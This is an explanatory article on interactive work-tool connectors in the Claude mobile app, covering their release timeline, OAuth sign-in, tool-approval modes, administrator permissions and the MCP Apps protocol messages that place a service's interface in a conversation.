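# Work tools in the Claude mobile app: how Figma, Canva, Amplitude and other services run inside a phone conversation

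## What Anthropic released in March 2026

Claude is an AI assistant made by the American company Anthropic. A person types or speaks a request, and a large language model (a program that learned to continue text by training on vast amounts of it) writes the reply. Anthropic offers Claude on the web, as a desktop program and, since 2024, as a phone app. On 25 March 2026, it updated the phone app for iOS and Android so that outside work tools could show live, interactive interfaces inside a conversation.

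Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe the change in two sentences and link to a help page. According to the entry, the app could now connect to "fully interactive apps", and users could pull up live charts, sketch diagrams and build shareable assets in the conversation. The entry doesn't name any services or subscription plans.

Anthropic posted a demonstration video on the social network X. The Hans India's *Anthropic Expands Claude Mobile Capabilities, Bringing Work Tools to Smartphones* describes a clip in which users work with Figma, a design program, and Canva, which makes slides and graphics, without leaving the Claude app. The same report mentions dashboards from Amplitude, a service that charts how people use a website or app. Product Hunt's *Claude Mobile*, a listing on a site where people post new software and vote on it, gives three examples: exploring Figma designs, creating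 Canva slides and checking Amplitude dashboards. A member of the site's community wrote the listing, so it isn't reliable evidence of what Anthropic promised. It went up on 26 March, drew 462 votes and took second place for the day, according to *Claude Mobile* on hunted.space, which tracks such listings. The word "explore" doesn't make clear whether Claude on the phone can edit a Figma file and leave comments in it or only chat about it, and one commenter asked which it was.

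### Connectors, servers and tool calls

"Connector" is Anthropic's name for a link between a Claude account and an outside service. The link lets Claude read the user's data in that service and take actions there. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* gives three examples: creating an issue in Linear (which software teams use to track their work), sending a message in Slack, and searching files in Google Drive.

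Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking AI applications to tools and data. MCP defines the format of the messages between an application and a service, so a company can write one program that connects its service to any AI application that supports the standard.

An MCP server is a program, usually run by the tool's maker, that offers a service's functions and data to AI applications. The host is the application on the user's side that runs the conversation and connects to the servers. Here the host is Claude, whether on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop computer. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run one named function on a server. If a product manager asks Claude how many people signed up in each week of March, the model doesn't have the figures, but it can send Amplitude's server a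 tool call that names a charting function and gives the dates. The server then sends back a result.

The two kinds of connector differ in the form of that result. An ordinary connector returns text, such as figures, task titles or the contents of a file, which Claude works into a written answer. An interactive connector can also put a working interface in the conversation. Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude* gives the example of a question about a project's status. Claude describes the project if the connector returns only text, but an interactive connector opens the project's board from Asana, a task manager, in the conversation, where the user can tick off tasks or change their status and go on chatting. The interface is a small web page, called an MCP App, that comes from the service's own server. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can switch off the tool calls that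 produce the interface, and the rest of the connector keeps working.

The release note's phrase "live charts" could also describe a feature launched two weeks earlier, on 12 March 2026, which lets Claude draw its own charts and diagrams within a reply. Claude builds these from scratch, whereas the chart in an interactive connector is produced by the connected service's software, such as Amplitude's. Anthropic says Claude uses a service's interface when one suits the request and draws its own visual when none does, so a chart on a phone screen may not have come from a connector.

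### From the protocol to the phone

The phone update came sixteen months after the protocol. Connectors first reached Claude's users under the name Integrations, which Anthropic announced in a post dated 1 May 2025, *Claude can now connect to your world*. They began as a beta, or trial version, for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, with the cheaper Pro plan to follow, according to the news report *Anthropic releases integrations to connect popular apps to Claude*. Pro and Max are subscriptions for individuals, while Team and Enterprise are for organisations.

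Claude's phone app gained text connectors on 26 July 2025, according to Zhu's *How to Set Up Remote MCP on Claude iOS/Android Mobile Apps*. "Remote" means that the server runs on the internet and not on the user's own computer. Zhu wrote the guide because the setup was far from obvious, as users could use a connector in the phone app but could not configure one there. Subscribers had therefore been able to ask about their work from a phone and get an answer in text for eight months before the March 2026 update.

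Interfaces came first to larger screens. On 26 January 2026 Anthropic launched interactive connectors on the web and desktop, a change that Help Net Security's *Claude expands tool connections using MCP* contrasts with the earlier reliance on text alone. Anthropic's *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026) names nine services:

- Amplitude
- Asana
- Box
- Canva
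- Clay
- Figma
- Hex
- monday.com
- Slack

Salesforce was due to be added later. Thurrott's *Anthropic Brings Apps to Claude* omits Clay from its list of launch services, and Anthropic's help page, which lists only a selection of current services, omits monday.com.

OpenAI had already opened ChatGPT to outside apps the previous October, with Canva and Figma among the first there as well, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Asana, Figma, Slack, and more tools directly into Claude*. OpenAI and Anthropic both built on MCP. Anthropic used a new extension of the protocol, and an interface that a service builds for Claude can also work in other AI products that adopt the extension.

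The phone update came one day short of two months later. It changed the host apps, so that Claude for iOS and Android could display the interfaces already available on the web and desktop.

### Who could use it, and when

Access widened in steps, first by device and then by plan.

| Date | What became available | Devices | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | Text connectors on phones | iOS and Android | Paid |
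| 26 January 2026 | Interactive connectors | Web and desktop | Pro, Max, Team, Enterprise |
| 11 February 2026 | Connectors for users who do not pay | No device named | Free; interactive connectors not mentioned |
| 25 March 2026 | Interactive connectors on phones | iOS and Android | No plan named |
| By 18 June 2026 | Interactive connectors for everyone | Web, desktop, iOS and Android | Free and paid |
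| 10 November 2026 | A tool's full site inside Claude | Web and desktop only | Free and paid |

The January row rests on reports from the time. MacRumors' *Claude AI Now Lets You Use Slack, Figma, and Canva* (2026) lists the feature as available on web and desktop for the four paid plans, and The Decoder and Thurrott agree. Anthropic's own January post is still dated 26 January and still begins "Starting today", but its last paragraph now offers the feature on mobile, web and desktop, to Free users as well as subscribers, and in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks. Anyone who relied on that page alone would wrongly conclude that phones and free accounts had interactive connectors from the first day. A copy saved on 18 June 2026 already lists mobile and the Free plan, and the present version adds a newer plan, Ultra, so Anthropic has edited the page at least twice.

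It is harder to tell when free users gained the interfaces. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Gets More Free Features as OpenAI Starts Showing Ads* (2026) reported that Anthropic opened several paid features to them on 11 February 2026, including connectors. 9to5Mac's list of newly free connectors includes Canva, Figma, monday.com and Slack, which were all among the nine from January. But a free user could have had the Canva connector and still received only text from it, and neither report says whether the interfaces were included. Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier as OpenAI prepares to stuff ads* lists "interactive responses" among the other improvements for free users, which could mean MCP Apps or something else. Anthropic's release notes have no entry for the February change.

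When Anthropic limited a feature to certain subscribers in March 2026, it tended to name their plans in the release notes. The entries of 17 and 23 March, on controlling Cowork from a phone and on letting Claude operate a computer, both specify Pro and Max, but the entry of 25 March mentions no plan. This is weak evidence, but free users may well have had interactive connectors on their phones from the start. It is certain only that they gained the feature no earlier than 11 February, because they had no connectors before then, and no later than 18 June.

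Anthropic's support pages are inconsistent about which plans include connectors, because the company has updated them unevenly. An older page, *Browsing and connecting to tools from the directory*, describes web connectors as available only on paid plans on every device, including phones. In the later guide to connectors, they are available to all users. An FAQ page still lists them as unavailable on the Free plan, which is plainly out of date.

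The same page has a second restriction that mattered more to phone users. Claude for iOS and Android could use connectors that were already set up, but adding a new one required the web or desktop version. Zhu found the same in July 2025. Someone who owned only a phone would have had to open Claude in a browser before the March update was of any use. Anthropic has since begun to lift the restriction. Its *How Claude suggests connected apps* describes installing an app from the phone as a beta feature.

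By then the desktop had moved ahead again. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic let partners embed their whole applications in Claude, instead of the purpose-built views that connectors had shown before. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) lists Adobe and Atlassian among these partners and counts more than 9,000 connectors and plugins in Anthropic's marketplace, including text-only and community ones. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* that the full editors of Notion and Atlassian's Confluence, which companies use for shared documents, open under the user's own account. Cornelißen adds that every plan has access, including Free, and that Figma is still working on its version.

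The phone apps had none of these features at the November launch. In March, they gained an interface that opens within the conversation when users ask for something a connected service can show. A tool's full site, the panel that keeps a tool open beside the chat, and the option to pin a tool to Claude's menu are still available only on the web and desktop.

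## How Claude reaches a work tool and who approves its actions

A misunderstood request for a chart does little harm, but a request that changes something in a shared workspace needs more care. Suppose a designer types in the Claude mobile app, "Tell the design channel that Thursday's review has moved to Friday." Claude can do this only if the designer has connected a Slack account, Slack's server offers a function for posting messages, and the settings allow Claude to use it.

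### Connecting the account and signing in

The designer can now connect Slack from the phone, although Anthropic's current guide to connectors still describes connecting from the phone as a beta feature. Users still set up custom connectors mainly on the web or desktop, by entering a server's address. Connections belong to the Claude account, so a service the designer connects on a laptop also appears in the phone app at the next login.

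In a company, a Slack administrator must first install the Claude app in the workspace, and an owner of the company's Claude account must enable the Slack connector. Each member then signs in individually. Anthropic's setup page for these steps restricts the connector to Team and Enterprise plans. However, a 26 January update to Anthropic's *Claude and Slack* (2026) extends it to Pro and Max, and 9to5Mac's February list of connectors for free users included Slack. People on personal plans can probably connect it too, if their workspace's administrator has approved the Claude app.

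Most connectors use OAuth 2.0 for sign-in, a standard that lets one service get limited access to an account on another without receiving the password. According to Anthropic's *Get started with connectors*, the user chooses Connect, logs in to the service, grants the permissions Claude requests, and returns to Claude.

The login page belongs to Slack, so only Slack receives the password. Slack then shows the permissions that Claude is requesting. If the designer agrees, Slack sends back a short-lived code, which Anthropic exchanges for an access token. The token is a string of characters that stands for the designer's account and the permissions they granted, and Claude sends it with later requests to Slack in place of a password. The designer can end the access by disconnecting Slack in Claude's settings, without changing their password.

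These permissions are called "scopes" in OAuth, and Slack lists the scopes that each function needs. Posting a message requires `chat:write`, while reading a public channel requires `channels:history`. If the designer's token lacks `chat:write`, Slack will not post the message, even if Claude's settings allow it. Slack also accepts requests only from AI applications that have a registered Slack app, so administrators can approve or refuse each application.

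Claude gets no more access than the designer has. If the designer can't open a private Slack channel, Claude can't reach it through the connector either. The exception is a custom connector that uses a shared credential, such as one key for a whole team. Everyone who uses that connector can reach any data the key gives access to, including data they couldn't see under their own accounts.

A connector's interactive views, called MCP Apps, use the access the user granted when connecting the service and need no further permission. Anthropic doesn't support purchases through these in-chat views, but that limit doesn't cover everything a connector can do. Some connected apps have a booking or purchase process, and Anthropic promises that Claude will ask the user to confirm the details before anything is final.

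### From the request to the message

After the designer connects Slack, Slack's server gives Claude a list of tools, which are named functions, each with a description and the arguments it takes. *Slack*, the connector's page in Anthropic's directory, lists eleven, including `slack_search_channels`, `slack_read_thread` and `slack_send_message`.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Claude can send Slack messages. The setup page covers only searching, and the FAQ describes the Slack connector as read-only. But the directory page and Slack's developer documentation both list a tool for sending messages, and Slack's guide for ordinary users includes Claude among the agents that can take actions in Slack for a user. The FAQ is wrong about several other things, so it's safe to conclude that Claude can send messages.

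Slack can change the list at any time. In May 2026, it added five tools, including ones that add emoji reactions, create channels and read files (Slack, 2026). None appears on the directory page. The OAuth scopes put some limit on such additions. For example, the reaction tool requires `reactions:write`, so if a token lacks that scope, the tool won't work until the user grants it.

Claude can use the connectors that the user has switched on for the conversation. Tool descriptions take up space in the model's context window, so Anthropic suggests that people with ten or more active connectors load them on demand. For some services, such as music, restaurant booking and rides, Claude may ask the user to pick an app first. Anthropic says Claude can use other connectors without asking the user to choose.

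The designer didn't mention Slack, but the word "channel" suggests it. Claude would probably make two tool calls. It would first use `slack_search_channels` to find the channel, since a workspace might have one for the design team and another for design feedback. It would then use `slack_send_message`, with the channel and the text as arguments. The designer specified neither exactly, so Claude has to choose the channel and write the message.

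If the settings require approval, Claude pauses before the second call and shows a prompt. Once the designer allows it, the call goes to Slack's servers from Anthropic's, not from the phone. The phone has only sent the designer's request to Anthropic, where the model runs. According to Anthropic's guide, its cloud also connects to custom connectors this way, even when the user is working in the desktop program. Anthropic's *Directory vs custom* confirms that directory connectors run on the same infrastructure, and Anthropic lists the mobile app among the products that share it.

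If a company's own MCP server sits behind a firewall, joining the company's private network on the phone won't help Claude reach it. The company has to allow connections from Anthropic's IP addresses. A setting that keeps the model's processing in the United States doesn't cover Slack or any other connected service, because each one handles data on its own servers and its own terms.

Anthropic also collects the arguments and results of tool calls, according to its FAQ, and may train models on them if a consumer has opted in to training. Data from Team and Enterprise accounts is exempt. For consumers who have opted in, the FAQ conflicts with Anthropic's page about suggested apps, where the company says without qualification that it doesn't train Claude on data from a connected app.

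Slack's server receives the call as JSON-RPC, a text format for requests to run a function on another computer. The server checks the token and its scopes, posts the message on the designer's behalf and returns a result, which Claude reports in the conversation. Slack limits how often each tool can run, and administrators can review the activity in Slack's audit logs.

Slack's documentation lists no tool for editing or deleting a message. If Claude posts to the wrong channel, the designer has to open Slack and delete the message, perhaps after colleagues have read it.

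### Allow once, always allow or automatic approval

A prompt before `slack_send_message` runs is therefore the designer's last chance to catch a mistake. The designer can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow", or decline. Whether the prompt appears depends on the setting for that tool and, in Claude Cowork, on a mode that applies to the whole task. These modes now matter in ordinary conversations too, because on 16 September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with chat for Pro and Max subscribers on the web, desktop and phones.

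Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how the settings and modes combine:

| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs with no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Claude asks | Runs unless an automated check flags the action | Runs |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
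| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

The merged version offers only Manual and Auto. Auto is becoming the default on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Enterprise conversations normally start in Manual. In Auto mode, Claude could send the designer's message without a prompt, even if the sending tool is set to "Needs approval".

Approving each call suits messages because each approval covers one message to one channel, and the designer can check both. But Claude has to wait for the approval, which is awkward if the phone is in a pocket. The check is also less reliable on a small screen, where reading a long message takes scrolling, and someone who has already tapped through five prompts may not read the sixth.

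"Always allow" removes those interruptions and makes sense for searching and reading, which change nothing in Slack. For sending, it covers every later message, whatever the channel or wording. Users set "Always ask" on the web or desktop, but choosing "Always allow" on a phone overrides it. In Auto mode, "Always allow" also switches off the automated check unless the connector marks the tool as destructive, so a message could go out without review by a person or software.

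With Auto mode, the designer can put the phone away while Claude works. An automated check looks for signs of problems such as an attempt to send private data elsewhere or a prompt injection, which is text planted to make the model follow someone other than the user. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking for approval at each step.

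The check looks for unsafe actions, so it may not catch a polite message sent to the wrong channel in the designer's name. Anthropic tested Auto mode internally and with outside specialists before making it the default in Claude Code, its programming tool. However, it gives no error rates in the Cowork guide and warns that the check can miss risky actions. For messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic advises people to watch closely or return to Manual. Skip mode has no automated check, so it's a poor choice for anything that colleagues will see.

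The designer could set Slack's search and reading tools to "Always allow" and its sending tool to "Always ask". Anthropic is still rolling out "Always ask", so not every account has it. The setting applies only to the chosen tool, so Slack's separate tool for scheduling messages would need it too.

Claude can also prepare a draft. Slack's server can format a message and show a preview, and an interactive connector can display the draft in the conversation with a control for sending it. The designer then checks the message itself, which is easier on a phone than checking a list of arguments.

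### What administrators can restrict

On Team and Enterprise plans, owners can limit these choices for everyone by setting each connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". If they block `slack_send_message` and Slack's other writing tools, staff can still ask Claude what people decided in a channel last week. Owners can use the same settings to block only the tool calls that draw an interface. Individual users can switch off particular tools from a menu in the conversation.

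On 28 May 2026, two months after the phone update, Anthropic began letting Enterprise administrators set connector permissions by role. They can now give marketing and engineering different connectors, or different tools within the same connector. *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* gives an example with Jira, a program for tracking software work. An administrator can require approval for a role's Jira searches and block all other Jira actions. If a member with that role asks Claude to create a ticket, Claude replies that it has no tool to do so.

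Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* explains how role permissions combine with the organisation's policy. Suppose the designer has two roles, one that blocks `slack_send_message` and one that allows it with approval. Claude first takes the more permissive setting, "Needs approval", then compares it with the organisation's policy and applies the stricter of the two. If the organisation's policy is "Always allow", the designer still has to approve messages and can't choose "Always allow" personally. If the policy is "Blocked", no role can restore the tool.

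Blocking a tool in one of a member's roles has no effect if another of their roles permits it, although the settings page shows a warning. Role controls apply only to members whose role is set to "Custom", and everyone else follows the organisation's policy. A new role starts with "Needs approval" for every connector, but roles that existed when the controls were introduced started with "Always allow". An Enterprise account therefore gained no protection for those roles until someone changed the setting.

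Anthropic enforces the restrictions on its own servers, so they apply to phones too. The phone app's settings may still show a blocked tool as active, but Claude can't see the tool and the servers reject any call to it. If the permissions briefly fail to load, access stays blocked.

Owners who want a person to check every Slack message also need to review the Cowork settings. Auto mode can run a tool marked "Needs approval" without asking, and members can use it unless an owner turns it off. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes another setting, which lets members permanently approve tools that write data. It's off by default, so members have to approve these tools for each task. Custom connectors often don't mark which of their tools only read data, in which case members have to approve all of them for each task.

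In a training course for administrators, Anthropic recommends that most organisations start with read-only connectors. They can give a group write access once its work requires it and the person responsible for data risk agrees. The course also describes central sign-in, which connects staff through the company's identity system (the service that manages work logins), so they do not have to connect each account themselves. It works only with connectors whose makers support it.

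### Verified, Community and Custom connectors

The designer can't judge much about whether a server is trustworthy from the approval settings, because the connector's developer writes both the tools and the labels that mark them as read-only or destructive. Anthropic requires one of these labels on every tool in its Connectors Directory, the catalogue that phone, web and desktop users share.

A connector can have one of three labels:

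- **Verified:** Anthropic has tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and the connector met its directory policy at the time of review. A tick appears beside the name.
- **Community:** Anthropic has screened the connector but hasn't reviewed it in depth. Claude tells users this before they connect.
- **Custom:** The user added the connector by its address, and Anthropic hasn't reviewed it. Free users can add one.

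New submissions go through an automatic scan and normally appear as Community connectors. Anthropic selects some of the most useful for closer review, in which people test each tool. Developers can't apply for this review separately.

The tick is useful evidence that a connector works, but Anthropic says verification isn't a security audit. The developer still runs the server and can change its tools after the review. A Community connector has the same access as a Verified one if the user grants the same permissions. Anthropic doesn't require developers to prove that they own the web domain their server uses, so the name on a Community listing is weak evidence of who runs the connector.

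The Custom label can also appear on a connector the user installed from the directory. When a developer moves a server to a new address and updates the listing, existing connections keep using the old address and Claude relabels them as custom. The directory then shows the connector as not installed. The user has to remove the old connection before adding the new one, or both will remain in the account.

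## How a tool's interface appears in the conversation

An interactive connector's interface is a web page from the service's own server. MCP Apps, an optional extension of MCP, defines the rules for delivering and displaying the page, which are the same for every service.

Suppose a product manager has connected Amplitude and types on a phone, "Show signup conversion by traffic source this month." Amplitude's guide includes this sample request and lists the two tools that handle it. `query_amplitude_data` gets the figures, and `render_amplitude_chart` draws the chart. The connector's page in Anthropic's directory, *Amplitude*, also lists both tools.

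### A web page attached to a tool

*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) specifies how a server attaches a page to a tool. The server offers the page as a resource, MCP's term for content that a host can read, at an address that starts with `ui://`. A chart's address might be `ui://amplitude/chart`. The address doesn't work in a browser, because only a host connected to the server can request the page. The server includes the address in the `_meta.ui.resourceUri` field of the chart tool's description, so the host can match the page to the tool.

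The page is an HTML document that holds the chart's buttons and drawing code. The host delivers the product manager's figures later. Because the page doesn't change from one chart to the next, the host can fetch it before anyone asks for a chart, check it for malicious code, and reuse it. MCP-UI, an earlier project, put the page inside each tool result. That was easier for server developers, but a host couldn't load or review the page in advance.

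The host and the page communicate in JSON-RPC, the format the host already uses with the server. A request contains a method name (the operation to run), its parameters and an ID. The reply has the same ID, so the sender can match it to the request. A message without an ID is a notification and gets no reply. The messages travel through `postMessage`, a browser function that passes data between two pages without giving either access to the other's contents. A sandbox, or restricted environment, keeps the page from reaching the Claude app in any other way.

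### From discovery to teardown

The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* divides the process into five stages: discovery, initialization, data delivery, interaction and teardown.

When Claude connects to Amplitude's server, the host sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools with their descriptions, including the address of the chart page. The host can fetch the page straight away with `resources/read` or wait until the model calls the tool.

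The model responds to the product manager's request by calling `query_amplitude_data`. An older listing by Speakeasy, a developer tools company, describes the chart tool under its earlier name, `render_chart`. The chart tool draws the chart from a definition that the query tool returns, so the model has to call the query tool first.

OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* recommends the same division of work for ChatGPT, because attaching a page to every tool would make the app redraw the interface too often. The model can also narrow the results before showing them. In OpenAI's example, a property search can't filter homes by school zone, so the model picks the matching homes from a broader search and passes only those to the display tool.

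Initialization starts when the model calls `render_amplitude_chart`. Depending on the permission setting, Claude may first ask to display the app, according to Anthropic's developer guide. The host loads the page, and the page sends a `ui/initialize` request that lists the display modes it supports. The host's reply can include the theme, language, time zone, available space and platform (web, desktop or phone), which the page can use to choose a layout.

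The page then sends `ui/notifications/initialized`, and the host must wait for that message before sending any data. If a developer leaves out the code that starts this exchange, the tool call appears in the conversation but the interface stays invisible. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting MCP Apps* describes an invisible app as the most common problem in development and gives one other cause, a page with a height of zero.

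The host sends the data to the page in two notifications. `ui/notifications/tool-input` contains the arguments the model wrote for the call, and `ui/notifications/tool-result` contains the result from Amplitude's server. The page can then draw the chart. The host can also forward the arguments while the model is still writing them, in `ui/notifications/tool-input-partial`, so that the page can show progress. If the user stops the call, the host sends `ui/notifications/tool-cancelled`.

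During the interaction stage, the page can call tools on its own server with `tools/call`, add a message to the conversation with `ui/message`, and give the model new information with `ui/update-model-context`. It can also request to open a link or change the display mode, but the host can refuse.

The host sends `ui/resource-teardown` before it removes the page, and it should wait for a reply so that the page can save unfinished work. The specification does not yet define a standard way to save and restore a page's state, and leaves this to a later version. A filter the user has applied may therefore disappear unless the host or the service stores it.

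### Which taps involve the model

The product manager now sees conversion for several traffic sources and taps "Paid search" to see only that source. According to Anthropic's launch post, users can explore trends in an Amplitude chart and adjust its parameters. Amplitude's guide describes the tools but not the messages each tap triggers, so this example uses the steps the specification allows.

If the page already has separate figures for each source, its own code redraws the chart and sends nothing. If it needs new figures, it sends the host a request like this one, with simplified arguments:

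```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_amplitude_data",
    "arguments": { "source": "paid search" }
  }
}
```

The host forwards the call to Amplitude's server and returns the result to the page. The call goes through Anthropic's servers, like the model's own tool calls, but the model isn't involved, so the product manager waits only for the network and the query.

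| What happens | Message | Does the model take part? |
|---|---|---|
| The product manager asks for a chart | An ordinary chat message | Yes, it chooses the tools and writes their arguments |
| The app loads the chart page | `resources/read`, then `ui/initialize` | No |
| The page receives the figures | `ui/notifications/tool-result` | No, though the model gets a text version |
| A tap filters figures the page already has | None | No |
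| A tap needs new figures | `tools/call` | No |
| The page reports the new filter | `ui/update-model-context` | Not until the next chat message |
| A tap on a button asks Claude to explain the chart | `ui/message` | Yes, it replies |
| The product manager types "Compare that with last month" | An ordinary chat message | Yes, it may call the tools again |

Salomon and Yosef, who created MCP-UI, co-wrote the specification, in which the host routes a page's `ui/message` through the model but forwards its `tools/call` straight to the server. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026) gives a different account, reporting a talk in which the two said that the host routes each click back through the model. The specification is the better guide, since developers build their hosts from it.

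A tap can also change data if the page calls a tool that writes to the service. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, every action from an interface goes through the same consent path as a direct tool call. But the specification makes it optional for a host to ask for further approval, so the host decides whether tapping a button is enough.

### Text for the model, data for the chart

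A tool result can have three parts. `content` is text for the model, such as a sentence giving the month's conversion rate for each source. `structuredContent` is data for the interface, such as daily figures for every source. `_meta` holds details such as the time of the query. Salomon and colleagues recommend keeping `structuredContent` and `_meta` out of the model's context, the material it can draw on when it replies. A chart can then have thousands of data points without filling the context.

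The drawback is that Claude may not have the figures the user is looking at. If the product manager asks about a dip on the 14th and the text contained only monthly rates, Claude has to query Amplitude again to answer properly.

Filtering a chart can widen the gap between what the product manager sees and what Claude has in its context. After the product manager taps to show only paid search, the text in Claude's context still covers every source. If they then type "Why is it so low?", Claude may not be able to tell what "it" refers to.

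The page can prevent this by sending `ui/update-model-context` with a short note, such as "The user is viewing paid search only." Each note replaces the page's previous one, so if the user taps through five filters before typing anything, the host should give the model only the last note. Sending these notes is optional, so some services may keep Claude better informed than others. The host can choose whether to show the notes to the user.

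`ui/message` immediately adds a message to the conversation in the user's name, and Claude responds to it. The host can ask for the user's consent first.

Servers can also choose who may call each tool. By default, both the model and the page can. If the server marks a tool as visible only to the app, the host leaves it off the model's list and accepts calls to it only from that server's own pages. The specification's example is `refresh_dashboard`, which reloads the data on screen. A refresh button needs this tool, but the tool's description would only take up space in the model's context. A server can instead reserve a tool for the model, and the host must then reject any call to it from a page.

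None of this lets Claude change a chart already on the screen. When Salomon and Yosef spoke in April 2026, each tool call replaced the current interface with a new one, which is disruptive in a dense dashboard. They were working on a proposal called app tools, which would let the model call functions provided by the page.

Anthropic's developer guide now includes app tools, which Claude can use to change a list on screen or the rows the user has selected. They require a remote server, and Anthropic tells developers to check whether their organisation has access. If Amplitude added app tools, the product manager could type "Only paid search" and Claude could filter the existing chart.

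### When there is no interface

A host that supports MCP Apps sends each server the extension's identifier, `io.modelcontextprotocol/ui`, and the types of page it can display. The server can then offer tools with interfaces to hosts that support them and text-only versions to other hosts. Even a tool with an interface must return meaningful text, so a host that can't display the page can still give an answer. Until March 2026, people using Claude on a phone got only that text.

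A large result can also leave the page empty. When a result exceeds about 150,000 characters and Claude's code execution sandbox (a separate environment where it runs programs) is active, Claude saves the result there as a file. The page receives a pointer to the file instead of the data, so it loads but has nothing to display.

At 100 characters a row, the limit allows about 1,500 rows. A month's conversion rates fit easily, but a list of individual sign-ups could exceed it. Anthropic gives the limit for Claude.ai and Claude Desktop but doesn't mention the phone apps. The limit probably applies to them too, because their tool calls go through the same servers.

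Anthropic advises developers to return a summary or the first page of results and let the interface fetch the rest with its own tool calls. For long documents and images, the first result can contain a preview, and a separate tool can load the full version. A user who gets an empty chart can try a shorter period or fewer categories.

### From MCP-UI to an official extension

MCP-UI showed that a server could send an interface over MCP, and companies including Shopify, Postman and Hugging Face adopted it. MCP-UI had struggled to get attention at an early summit, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, but four days later OpenAI released its Apps SDK, a kit for building apps that run inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) is dated 6 October 2025, so the November launch date in the specification is wrong.

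The Apps SDK also built on MCP, but its interfaces weren't compatible with those of MCP-UI. A company that wanted its interface in several AI applications had to maintain a version for each. On 21 November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the creators of MCP-UI proposed MCP Apps as a common standard. The proposal, which Model Context Protocol's announcement describes as intentionally lean, supported only HTML pages supplied by the server.

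The proposal discusses letting a server point to an existing website, which would have been among the easiest options for many companies. It defers the idea, partly because of concerns about how hosts would review the site and what the model could see of it. Anthropic has since added a similar option. The full editors that partners could bring to Claude from November 2026 are websites loaded in a frame inside an MCP App.

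The stable version came out on 26 January 2026, the same day as Claude's interactive connectors. A preview edition of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, supported it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project called it the first official extension to MCP and said ChatGPT's support would start that week. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* lists compatibility under February.

The project released a new version of MCP on 28 July 2026. MCP Apps, one of the protocol's two official extensions, has its own version number, so the interface rules can change without a new version of the whole protocol. In July, the MCP documentation still listed the January text as the stable version of MCP Apps, with a new draft in development.

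Before the July release, a host opened a session with one copy of a server and had to send later calls to that copy. Now each request carries the information the server needs, so any copy of Amplitude's server could handle a tap on the chart. Hosts also declare their support for MCP Apps with every request instead of only at the start. The release didn't change `ui/initialize`, which belongs to the extension and runs between the host and the page. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said on release day that support was still rolling out across Claude's products.

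### One codebase for Claude and ChatGPT

When MCP Apps became stable, the Model Context Protocol project promised developers they could reach many AI applications "without writing a single line of client-specific code." This is largely true for simple interfaces. Claude and ChatGPT use the same messages to deliver a result, call a tool from the page and add a message to the conversation. The shared software kit produces the metadata each host needs and detects which host the page is running in.

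The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Working Group Charter* is more cautious. It lists apps that run unmodified across several major hosts as a measure of success, and the tests for this are still in progress. ChatGPT also added support in stages, and didn't provide the standard style settings, which let a page match the app's colours, until May 2026.

Some code still has to differ between hosts, because a page that handles its own sign-in needs a fixed web address and each host has its own format for one. Claude's is the first 32 characters of a hash (a code computed from the connector's address) followed by `.claudemcpcontent.com`. If a developer enters anything else, Claude shows an error instead of the app.

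ChatGPT has functions for payments, file selection, pop-up windows and saved interface state that the standard doesn't cover. OpenAI advises developers to check whether each function is available and provide an alternative where it isn't. Claude has its own additions, including a way to open an app without asking for it in a conversation. The user opens it from the Artifacts page, which holds things Claude has made.

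The two hosts can also handle the same result differently. According to OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT's model receives `structuredContent`, but the specification recommends keeping it for the interface. A developer who puts thousands of data points there to save space in the model's context may therefore save space in only one of the hosts.

Companies can also offer different tools to each host. Amplitude gives ChatGPT only some of its tools by default, and users can get the rest by adding a setting to the server's address. Someone who uses both Claude and ChatGPT has to connect Amplitude to each one separately.

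### Charts that Claude draws itself

Since 12 March 2026, Claude has drawn charts itself. It writes them in HTML and SVG, a text format for describing shapes, and doesn't use image generation. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Create Interactive Visuals Directly in Conversations* reports that the feature was available to all users, but that weather and recipe cards didn't display in the iOS app at launch.

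These visuals can look much like a connector's interface, and the Agentic AI Foundation says they also run on MCP Apps. But the model writes the code and the numbers in them, so it can miscopy a number or mislabel an axis even if the data came from Amplitude.

Amplitude's own chart takes its figures directly from the server, but it can still show the wrong data because the model chooses the event, dates and grouping for the query. If the model counts visits to the signup page as completed sign-ups, Amplitude will accurately chart the visits instead of the sign-ups. The chart tool returns a link for editing the chart in Amplitude, where the product manager can check those choices.

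## How the interface is fitted to a phone

Claude loads the same page on a phone as in a browser, so a service doesn't have to build a separate interface for phones. The page must adapt to a narrow screen and to fingers instead of a mouse pointer. Anthropic publishes guidelines for the developers who build these pages. Some are advice, such as how many buttons to put on a card. Others describe what the phone app does even if the developer didn't intend it, such as cutting off a page that is too tall.

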